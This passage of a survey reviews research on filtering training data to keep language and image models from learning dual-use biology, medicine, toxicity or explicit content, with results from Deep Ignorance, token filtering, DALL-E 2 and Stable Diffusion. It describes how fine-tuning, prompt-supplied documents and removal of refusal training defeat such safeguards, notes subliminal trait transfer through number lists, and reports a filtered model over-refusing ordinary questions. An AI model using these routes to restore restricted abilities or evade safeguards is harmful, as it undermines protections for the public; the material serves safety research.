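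In most of these experiments, the restricted content is a field of knowledge. Researchers remove text containing that knowledge from a dataset, train one model on the remaining text and another on the full dataset, and compare the two models' knowledge of the field.

### Leaving out part of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to keep the models from learning dual-use biology, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause harm. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

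The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the subject. More than 90 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and removes those it classifies as relevant, so a harmless article with two listed terms can stay.

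Searching for words takes little computation and the classifier processes only a small part of the data, so even the most computationally demanding version of the filter added only 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training. In the researchers' tests, the word list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents. That recall is higher than Creţu and colleagues achieved with any of their image and caption detectors, but about half of the documents the word list flagged were irrelevant.

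Most of the training data was web text, but the last 50 billion tokens included more science and more exam-style questions. The researchers tried different filters on the two parts. Where the table below gives only the word list, the filter removed every document with two or more listed terms.

| Filter on the main data | Filter on the last 50 billion tokens | Biology score, four answers shown | Biology score, answers rated separately | General ability |
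|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

There are two biology scores because multiple-choice questions can often be answered correctly without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46 per cent on the original questions, and three other language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when given only the answers. The first score therefore excludes the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly. The second uses the full set, except for 197 questions that do not work without the alternatives in view. For this score, the model was given each question without the alternatives. A program then measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable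 one as its choice. Guessing at random would give 25 per cent on either test.

The filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over chance on the first test, but scored about as well as random guessing on the second. On the first test, they may have used knowledge from documents the filter missed, or ruled out bad answers using general biology and clues in the wording. Unfamiliarity with the test format does not explain their lower scores, because a filtered and an unfiltered model each improved by only two points after training on about 99,000 more multiple-choice questions.

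Filtering did not clearly harm general ability, measured as the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Two of the filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered one, but this is probably not a real benefit of filtering. Most of the gain came from a single reading test, where scores also rose by eight to ten points after extra training on multiple-choice questions.

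Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The score on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on harmless tests. The researchers call this a 33 per cent reduction because the model's lead over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model's lead was so small that the experiment gives little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knew the subject well.

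Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that does well in tests can still work poorly as a filter. Their most accurate classifier, a large Claude model with written instructions, was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used it to double-check the documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. With this second check, filtering no longer reduced the trained model's score on harmful knowledge, which instead rose slightly. They suspect that the AI-written documents in their classifier test were too unlike real web pages.

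### How much fine-tuning the models withstood

*Deep Ignorance* then tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing biology knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned their filtered models on about 24,000 scientific papers from the excluded field, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They knew of no earlier study that had tested an open-weight language model so heavily. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant to relearning the material at the end of the run.

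They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Before any fine-tuning, the two methods worked about equally well. Fine-tuning on ordinary text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is consistent with the idea that circuit breaking only hides an ability that filtered models lack.

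One attack, which changed a filtered model's internal signals while it processed a question, did raise the model's score when the four answers were visible, but not when the program rated them separately. The researchers suspect that the attack made the models better at guessing. Circuit breaking made a filtered model more resistant to this attack and to prompts that included sample questions with their answers.

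*Deep Ignorance* tested attacks of up to 10,000 steps, but it acknowledges that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. The longest attack took about 34 processor-hours (two processors for 17 hours), while training one of the models took about 15,600. Creţu and colleagues want it to be about as hard to alter an open-weight model as to train one from scratch, and this test used less than 0.25% of the processor time that training took. A better attack might also need fewer steps.

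The researchers expect obtaining suitable text to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. The text alone cost less than that, but real instructions for doing harm would probably be harder to collect than the harmless papers in this experiment. Nobody knows how the quality of the collected text affects what a model learns from it.

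The researchers also had a language model rewrite the scientific papers to contain errors, then mixed the results into the last part of the training data. This often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The false papers may have taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford asked whether a filter has to remove whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for restricted content and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. About 77 per cent of the documents in their web data contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those were about medicine. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical phrases in the documents it keeps.

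Their alternative labels every token, and they tried two ways of handling the tokens labeled medical. Masking lets the model read a medical token as context but does not train it to predict that token. Removal also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. At every level of medical ignorance they compared, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

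Rathi and Radford produced the labels with a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal signals into features that people can often describe, such as references to health. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. Labeling the full dataset this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier.

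They then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown in training. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls slowly and steadily as training computation increases. Let L_f be the filtered model's loss on medical text, and L_b the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same computation. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the computation, then

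slowdown = (L_f / L_b)^(1/α)

The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

These slowdowns differ far more than the losses behind them because α is small. If α were 0.05, for example, a loss about 19 per cent higher would give a slowdown of 30, and a loss about 56 per cent higher would give one of 7,000. The larger figure is less certain because it seems to extend the trend beyond the models Rathi and Radford measured. In this kind of training, computation grows with the square of the model's size, so an unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the computation would have only about 22 million weights, a third of the size of the smallest model in the series.

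The filtered models also scored close to random guessing on two medical exams. When models trained with token filtering answered open questions about health, an AI judge rated their answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, said that a cold is a lack of heat. Scores in science and other subjects did not noticeably fall, apart from a slight loss in biology.

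The slowdown also grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but the largest model tested was very small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter.

### Learning from what the filter misses

GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents, so a model may need little text to learn something. A token filter could have removed the French and kept the English. But GPT-2 didn't become fluent, and the example doesn't show how ability depends on the amount of text that remains. Rathi and Radford tested this more directly by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. When the classifier made few mistakes, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but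 further errors mattered less once it made many. A classifier that is good but not excellent may therefore lose much of the benefit of filtering.

A developer can partly make up for a weak classifier by removing anything that looks even slightly medical. This removes nearly all the medical text and a good deal of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In the experiments, this improved the balance between lost medical ability and preserved general ability as models grew, but made each model somewhat worse at everything.

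A token classifier trained on labels for whole documents worked only slightly less well than one trained on labels for individual tokens. The timing of the filter mattered more than the detail of the labels, since starting it 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) finds that large models with enough training can extract useful information even from very noisy text, and that with enough computation, the best filter is no filter. Mohri studied filters meant to improve a model in general, not to make it ignorant of one subject. Still, if larger models learn more from poor text, they may also learn more from the restricted text that a safety filter misses. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's trend, because filtered models can learn more as they grow while unfiltered ones improve even faster.

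Sometimes a filter cannot find the relevant data because no document mentions the subject. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes one such case, subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes acts obsessed with cats too. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in two smaller open-weight models.

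A filter that looks for mentions of cats could not prevent this. The problem could affect developers who train on text from other models, which is now common. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. If that is right, subliminal learning may be less of a concern when a developer trains a model from scratch. The experiments transferred a behavioral trait, and they do not show that a model could learn virology or chemistry from lists of numbers.

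### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Language models can learn a task or a fact from their prompt and use it immediately, without any change to their weights. A person who can't alter a model can therefore still supply knowledge it lacks. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this defeats filtering and unlearning as ways of controlling what a model does. They call the return of missing knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning".

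They illustrate this with a developer who wants a model to know nothing about tigers. In their example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, and a tiger is a big, striped cat. Even if the training data never mentions tigers, a user can define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can then reason about tigers. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would ruin the model's knowledge of zebras. Composite concepts cause the same difficulty for image filters, except that here the user states the combination in words.

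Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, but the paper's argument applies even to perfect filtering. A model that has never trained on tigers is the ideal outcome of unlearning, yet it can still use the concept if a prompt defines it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and outputs.

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models and an unfiltered model on 1,000 new biology questions. The researchers wrote the questions with the help of a language model, basing each one on the abstract of a scientific paper. In a closed-book test, the models received only the question. In an open-book test, they also received the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered model.

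This test mainly measured reading comprehension, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. Using a textbook to solve a problem that the textbook doesn't discuss is much harder, and a model with no background in the field might fail at it. Rathi and Radford noticed that their filtered models repeated medical words from the prompt but almost always used them incorrectly. Those models were about a quarter of the size of the ones in *Deep Ignorance* and had to answer open questions without a source, so the two results do not conflict. Together they suggest that filtering may still hinder a user who supplies a document but needs the model to do more than look something up, though no one has tested this properly.

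Filtering alone did not stop models from using information in the prompt, but adding circuit breaking did. A filtered model with circuit breaking failed to answer the biology questions correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did, so each method covered a weakness of the other. However, an attack that combined fine-tuning with relevant documents in the prompt defeated every model, including those with both safeguards.

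How much this matters depends on where the document comes from. If anyone can find it with a search engine, the model adds little, because the person could just read it. The greater risk, which a simple open-book test can't measure, is that a capable model helps someone understand and apply material they could find but not use.

### Why removing toxic text can backfire

Filtering has worked less well against insults and hate speech than against scientific knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior than unfiltered ones.

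Removing toxic text may even make a model harder to control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that earlier work by Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. To study the effect on control, Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between zero and 25 per cent of the data.

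As expected, training on more 4chan text made the models more toxic, but it also made their toxicity easier to reduce. Li and colleagues identified the direction in a model's internal signals that corresponds to toxicity, then pushed the signals the other way as the model wrote. With this steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none, although the benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text became too large.

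Their explanation is that a model needs examples of toxicity to represent it as a separate idea. A network has to store more features than it has internal dimensions, so some features share directions. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of feature i by how closely its direction vᵢ lines up with that of any other feature:

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

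An entanglement value of 0 means that a feature has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it is indistinguishable from another feature. In a tiny artificial model, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. If toxicity is entangled with harmless ideas, steering a model away from toxicity damages those ideas too. In the larger models, a simple classifier detected toxic text from the internal signals slightly more accurately when the training data had included 4chan posts.

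A model that knows nothing about medicine might likewise fail to recognize medical questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. With masking, the refusal rate was slightly below the unfiltered model's. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

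Rathi and Radford suggest that recognizing an unfamiliar subject is easier than recognizing toxicity. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a filtered model only has to detect words that were rare in its training data. Toxic text mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text, and is toxic because of how they are combined. In a further test that supports this explanation, the filtered models could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medicine as a whole, but would struggle to make it refuse one branch and discuss another.

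*Deep Ignorance* speculates more broadly that filtering should work for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which do not require any particular facts. The results so far fit this distinction, but few studies have tested it, and those that did used different models and different attacks.

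Image models show a similar pattern. Filtering worked best for content with distinctive details, such as a painter's brushwork, and worst for violence and humiliation, which a model can assemble from harmless parts.

### Why text seems to resist fine-tuning better than images

Fine-tuning on 200 pictures taught an image model a character absent from its training data, while fine-tuning on 300 million tokens did not fully restore the biology knowledge missing from the models in *Deep Ignorance*. No experiment has compared text and images under matching conditions, so any explanation for this difference, including that filtering works better on text, is partly conjecture.

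The most obvious difference is how much the model has to learn from fine-tuning. A cartoon character is one concept, and each picture of it shows nearly everything the model needs to learn. A field of biology consists of thousands of separate facts, and learning one often reveals little about the next. This may be why the biology took more data. A fairer comparison would teach a filtered language model a single fact, or teach an image model several thousand unfamiliar objects. The image model might then need a lot of data too.

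The models' existing knowledge probably matters too. An image model that can draw cats and cartoons has most of what it needs to draw a cat-like cartoon character. General biology knowledge also helps a language model, but it doesn't include the specific facts needed to answer exam questions.

Researchers also judge success differently for image and language models. For an image model, they count the attempts needed to get one acceptable picture, which the user can recognize on sight. For a language model, they usually report the share of questions it answers correctly. If it is right a third of the time, a user who doesn't already know the answers can't tell which third is correct. Researchers can therefore conclude that a safeguard failed for images but worked for text, even when the two models are equally reliable.

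Text filtering can look weak when it is measured differently. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for language models with up to about a billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took for document filtering, token filtering and two methods that extend document filtering.

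| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and unlearning | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a short novel, were enough to undo document filtering by this measure. That is a 3,000th of what the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. The different choice of measure probably explains much of this gap, but may not explain all of it, because the models, subjects and filters also differed. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common phrases, long before it has learned enough medicine to pass an exam.

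Rathi and Radford used the same kind of measure and also found only a small advantage for document filtering. Their largest model needed 1.5 times as much fine-tuning after document filtering as after unlearning. Masking medical tokens raised this ratio to three, and removing them raised it to 13. By contrast, *Deep Ignorance* filtered documents, tested its models with exam questions, and found a more than tenfold advantage over the best methods applied after training.

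Besides filtering out medical documents, Glarou and Jaggi took one training step in the opposite direction on some of them after every 50 ordinary steps, which made the model worse at predicting them (last column of the table). In the largest model, this raised the amount of fine-tuning needed by a factor of 20. It had almost no effect on how well the model predicted other text, though it hurt performance on biology slightly more than filtering alone did. The benefit grew with model size, while the benefit of unlearning after training stayed small.

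Two million tokens is still only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's training text, so even with suppression, the effort is far less than training from scratch. Suppression also requires the developer to keep and use the restricted material, which may be acceptable for medical papers but not for content that is illegal to possess.

To measure how much of text filtering's apparent strength comes from the amount of material removed, researchers could fine-tune a filtered model on half of the missing topics and test it on both halves. If scores rose only on the fine-tuned topics, an adversary would have to supply nearly everything the filter removed, so the size of the field would itself offer protection. Higher scores on both halves would mean that the model was filling gaps using its earlier training, and a modest collection of documents might then restore far more knowledge than it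 contained.

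## What released systems show

The experiments on images and text used models that researchers had trained to test one change at a time. Released systems are larger and far more widely used, but the effect of filtering their data is harder to isolate. Most developers keep their training data secret, and a new version usually changes the network, the text encoder and the safeguards along with the data. If a filtered model produces restricted content less often than its predecessor, filtering is only one possible cause. But released systems can show how people respond to a restriction once they have the model, which laboratory experiments cannot.

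### What OpenAI removed from DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It reports that it removed images with graphic violence or sexual content from a training set of hundreds of millions of captioned images, using the method it had developed for GLIDE. For each category, it trained a classifier on a few hundred examples of images to remove and images to keep, then had people label more images that the classifier was likely to get wrong. To find images that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, noted which known examples they tended to miss, and searched the dataset for similar images.

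OpenAI set the classifiers to catch as much restricted content as possible, accepting many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the company's rules. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can easily train a model on something new later but will struggle to remove what it has already learned.

To check the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it. Commercial developers rarely publish comparisons this well controlled. However, OpenAI gave no figures and did not repeat the comparison with DALL-E 2 itself.

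Filtering also had the side effect of skewing some images further toward men. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. This may be because filtering made the word "woman" 14 per cent less frequent in the captions and the word "man" only 6 per cent less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often, and that its classifiers might be biased as well.

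OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example is a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Cats then make up two-thirds of what is left, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. To avoid choosing such categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each. It then gave each image x the weight

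w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so a dog's weight is (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. A cat's weight is (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat. OpenAI used a weak classifier for this because a strong one might have learned exactly what the filter removed instead of broad categories such as dogs.

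After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias. In the weighted captions, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1 per cent. The weights do not restore removed images, but they tend to be largest for images that resemble them. OpenAI did not report whether reweighting made the model's output more explicit again.

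OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data, but it also kept the weights closed, filtered prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious users. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that researchers still got some explicit images past these safeguards. They know of no evidence that anyone used the model on a large scale to make sexual images of real people. Any of the safeguards could explain that, so DALL-E 2's record after release does not show how much the data filtering contributed.

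### Stable Diffusion 2

Researchers can study Stable Diffusion more closely because its developer, Stability AI, published the weights of versions trained with and without a filter for explicit images. It released the first version in August 2022, after training it on web images with little filtering. For version 2.0, released that November, it removed training images that an automatic detector scored as likely to be explicit.

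According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model should not contain both children and sexual content, so the developer had to remove one or the other. This argument rests on compositional generalization. Stability AI removed the sexual content, whereas Creţu and colleagues removed images of children in their experiments.

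Some users accused the company of censorship, and one group planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Others noticed that the new version no longer imitated popular artists and assumed that Stability AI had removed their work. Mostaque denied this and attributed the change to the text encoder. The first version had used OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned about many artists and celebrities. Version 2 used a replacement trained on public data that contained far fewer of them. Stable Diffusion had apparently lost the ability to imitate these artists, although nobody had tried to remove it. The new encoder may also have contributed to any fall in explicit output.

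The filter had removed many harmless pictures too. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had drastically reduced the number of people in the training data, which made people harder to generate. Within weeks of releasing version 2.0, the company released version 2.1, which it made by training version 2.0 further with a looser filter. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) describes the new threshold as much more lenient. Microsoft, which distributes version 2.1, still lists a threshold of 0.1 and calls it conservative, a description that fits version 2.0 better.

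Mostaque also told critics that they could fine-tune the model on explicit images themselves, since adding content is much easier than removing it. OpenAI had given the same reason for aggressively filtering DALL-E 2's training data. But anyone could fine-tune Stable Diffusion, whereas OpenAI controlled what was added to DALL-E 2.

### How much the filter achieved

Version 2.0 still produced nudity in later tests, although Artnet News had reported at its release that the filter had "removed the ability" to create explicit images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 4,703 prompts from a collection introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). Many of the prompts do not mention anything explicit. In one category that the researchers checked by hand, version 2.0 produced 60 per cent fewer explicit images than version 1.4.

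The researchers' own method, a form of concept removal applied to version 1.4, eliminated that category and reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Changing the finished model therefore prevented more of this content under direct prompting than retraining on filtered data had, at a tiny fraction of the cost. However, most such removals have proved easy to undo by fine-tuning the model.

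Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, compared three versions on 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, with ten images per prompt. Most of the prompts came from users and concerned sexual content. Version 2.1 produced fewer sexual images than version 1.5 for explicit words, but it still produced nude figures for some prompts about art, possibly because the detector had let through nudes in paintings and drawings. Creţu and colleagues point out that the filtering followed no formal definition of what it should remove, which makes such failures hard to explain.

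Kamachee and colleagues counted altered versions of the models on a large sharing site. The table combines their counts with the results of Wu and colleagues, who tested versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL.

| Version | Explicit training images | Output judged unsafe | Altered models labeled explicit | Explicit models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little filtering | 20.9% | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2 | Filtered, then filtered less strictly | 14.4% | 186 | 20 |
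| XL (July 2023) | Not disclosed | 11.3% | 19,015 | 69 |

Kamachee and colleagues call version 2 a notable success for data filtering, though they acknowledge that other changes to the model or users' preferences may have contributed. The number of explicit altered models fell to about a two-hundredth of its earlier level. But judging by the last column, the number of other altered models also fell, from about 76,000 to about 900, roughly an eightieth of its earlier level. Most of the decline therefore came from people avoiding version 2 for almost every purpose. The ratio of explicit altered models to others also fell, by more than half.

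The filter may have caused some of this unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote one forum post that says users abandoned version 2.0 because it could not generate explicit content. Another says it was also poor at celebrities and artists, a weakness Mostaque blamed on the text encoder. The shortage of people in the training data could also have put off users with harmless aims.

Version XL produced the smallest share of unsafe images in the prompting test but had the highest ratio of explicit altered models to other altered models. The test measures what the model produces as released, while the ratio depends on what users want to add, so a low score on such a test is a poor guide to how people will use an open-weight model. Version XL was also much larger and made better pictures, which gave people a reason to fine-tune it even if it lacked the content they wanted.

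Researchers disagree about whether Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion XL. Wu and colleagues suspect that it did, because the model produced fewer unsafe images. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company resumed training on explicit images, because use for explicit content rose. Stability AI has not disclosed enough to settle the question.

The secrecy also makes changes in bias hard to interpret. When Wu and colleagues requested pictures of people in ten occupations, version 1.5 produced only one gender for two of the occupations, and version XL did so for eight. OpenAI had found that filtering could cause such a shift, but nobody without access to the training data can tell whether it did here.

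### Seventeen models over three years

Friedrich and colleagues ran mostly adversarial test prompts on 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of output that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm content rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat.

Newer models tended to produce more unsafe output, though not consistently. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe output is 0.58, where 1 would mean that every newer model was less safe than every older one. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the models as independent, but some came from the same developer, and models from different developers often share components.

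Differences in scope may explain why the survey seems to conflict with the fall in unsafe output that Wu and colleagues measured. They followed one family of models until July 2023 and used mainly sexual prompts, while the survey includes many developers, later releases and nine categories of harm. Sexual content may have become harder to generate in that one family while other unsafe content became easier across the field.

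Friedrich and colleagues suggest that developers filter out explicit images but remove comparatively little violence, hate and self-harm. This would explain why nudity did not rise with the other categories, and it fits their controlled experiments, where removing unsafe images had a large effect on nudity. But developers also suppress nudity in other ways, such as further training after the main run, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these methods from those of filtering.

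They also suggest that newer models score worse because they are more capable and realistic, which is also how they explained the effect of fine-tuning on attractive pictures. The size of the trend supports this kind of explanation. Six points a year adds up to about 20 points over the survey, twice the difference between models trained on the cleanest and most contaminated sets in their experiments, so a change in the share of unsafe training images is unlikely to account for all of it. Larger networks are not an obvious explanation either, because tripling the size of their own model did not raise its unsafe rate. Better captions, text encoders and training pictures remain possible causes.

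Developers also define safety differently, so one that aims only to prevent illegal content may meet its own standard and still do badly on LlavaGuard's nine categories. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops open-weight image models, and so has inside knowledge of the field and a stake in how people interpret the results. The paper calls for developers to disclose more about their safeguards.

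### What developers disclose

Public statements about filtering are often too short to evaluate. Kamachee and colleagues examined the documentation of ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before October 8, 2025. They looked for measures against sexual images made without the subject's consent.

| Measure | Developers reporting it, out of ten |
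|---|---|
| Filtering explicit training data | 2 |
| Fine-tuning, unlearning or protection against tampering | 0 |
| Testing whether the model can produce explicit content | 2 |
| Testing after harmful fine-tuning | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Mentioning such images in the license | 5 |

One of the two developers that reported filtering described it in a single sentence of a technical report. The other mentioned it only in an email to Kamachee and colleagues, who wrote to all ten developers and received no other reply. The researchers read only English documents, so they may have missed details published in other languages. Some developers may also have filtered their data without reporting it.

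The developer that wrote the single sentence said it had scored and filtered all its training data, but people used its models heavily for explicit video. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the filter was probably not a strong safeguard. Their figures only partly support this. On one measure, the developer's model family accounted for 94 per cent of explicit videos but also 91 per cent of other videos, so its large share of explicit videos mostly reflects its popularity. On two other measures, its share of explicit material was one and a half to two and a half times its share of harmless material. That difference could come from fine-tuning by users, which a good filter would not prevent.

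A useful disclosure would include how the developer defined the excluded category, the filter's recall on a labeled sample, the amount of data removed, and the source of any reused components. Microsoft disclosed the source of reused components for Lens. To measure the filter's effect, outside researchers would also need a version trained without it, as OpenAI had with GLIDE. Developers have an obvious reason not to release the unfiltered version, but they could give testers supervised access to it.

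### Altered models and open release

Once users have the weights of an image generator, some alter it to depict particular people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 publicly available models of this kind, which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. The count omits privately shared models, and a download does not show what someone made with the model.

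Some of the people depicted were not well known. One had fewer than 10,000 followers on social media, so the original training data probably held fewer pictures of that person than the several hundred a model needs to learn a face, and fine-tuning made up for the shortage. Leaving someone's pictures out of the training data therefore does little to stop others from adding that person to an open-weight model.

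The deepfake count is weaker evidence about the effect of restricting a whole category, because the original models could already draw people. Adding one more face to such a model is much easier than adding the ability to draw people to a model trained without any images of them. Fewer users might have made the effort if developers had removed a broader category, but the count can't be used to estimate how many fewer.

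Counts of altered language models bear even less on filtering. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models, published between January 2024 and March 2026, in which people had removed the trained tendency to refuse requests, along with 8,164 compressed copies. These counts are evidence about refusal training in openly released models, but they do not show that anyone restored knowledge a developer had filtered out.

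Closed weights do not guarantee safety either. Kamachee and colleagues describe how, in late December 2025, people used the image editing in Grok, xAI's closed-weight system, to make sexual images of others without their consent. Grok generated up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour. The controls on the service failed, and removing the targets from the training data would not have helped, because users supplied the pictures themselves.

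Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering an open-weight model is worthwhile even when a determined user can succeed, because the extra effort deters some people. A common objection is that other models without such safeguards are already available. Stable Diffusion partly supports this objection, since anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1. If the company had filtered version 1 instead, those users would have had to add the missing content themselves or wait for another developer to release a model that included it.

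## What restriction costs and how safeguards can allow for its limits

Even a filter that only slows people down may be worth having if it does little harm. Most of the harm comes from deleting whole pictures or documents, which removes everything else in them along with the restricted content.

### What else a filter removes

Creţu and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in the models they had trained after filtering out pictures of children. They computed an overall quality score on four collections of captioned images, and filtering made a significant difference in only two comparisons. They then gave filtered and unfiltered models the one-word prompts "playground", "woman" and "mother", 50 times each, and had people rate the pictures. These narrower tests showed changes that were not apparent from the overall score.

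Filtering made it harder for the LAION-Face model to generate playgrounds, but not for the CC3M model. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children, so the filter probably removed most playground pictures too. More than half the pictures in CC3M contain no people, which may have left enough empty playgrounds to learn from. Filtering did not make women or mothers harder to generate, but raters judged the mothers from both filtered models to be older. The filtered LAION-Face model also generated women and mothers more often as paintings or in other stylized forms.

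A filter with fewer false alarms had mixed results. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women were no longer more stylized, but on CC3M, playgrounds became harder to generate and mothers became more stylized. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make the neighboring concepts easier to generate, but not to correct how the model depicts them. If a filter removes some kinds of mother more often than others, the remaining pictures are skewed regardless of their number, as DALL-E 2's filter skewed its pictures of chief executives.

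### Why one experiment found no loss of quality and another did

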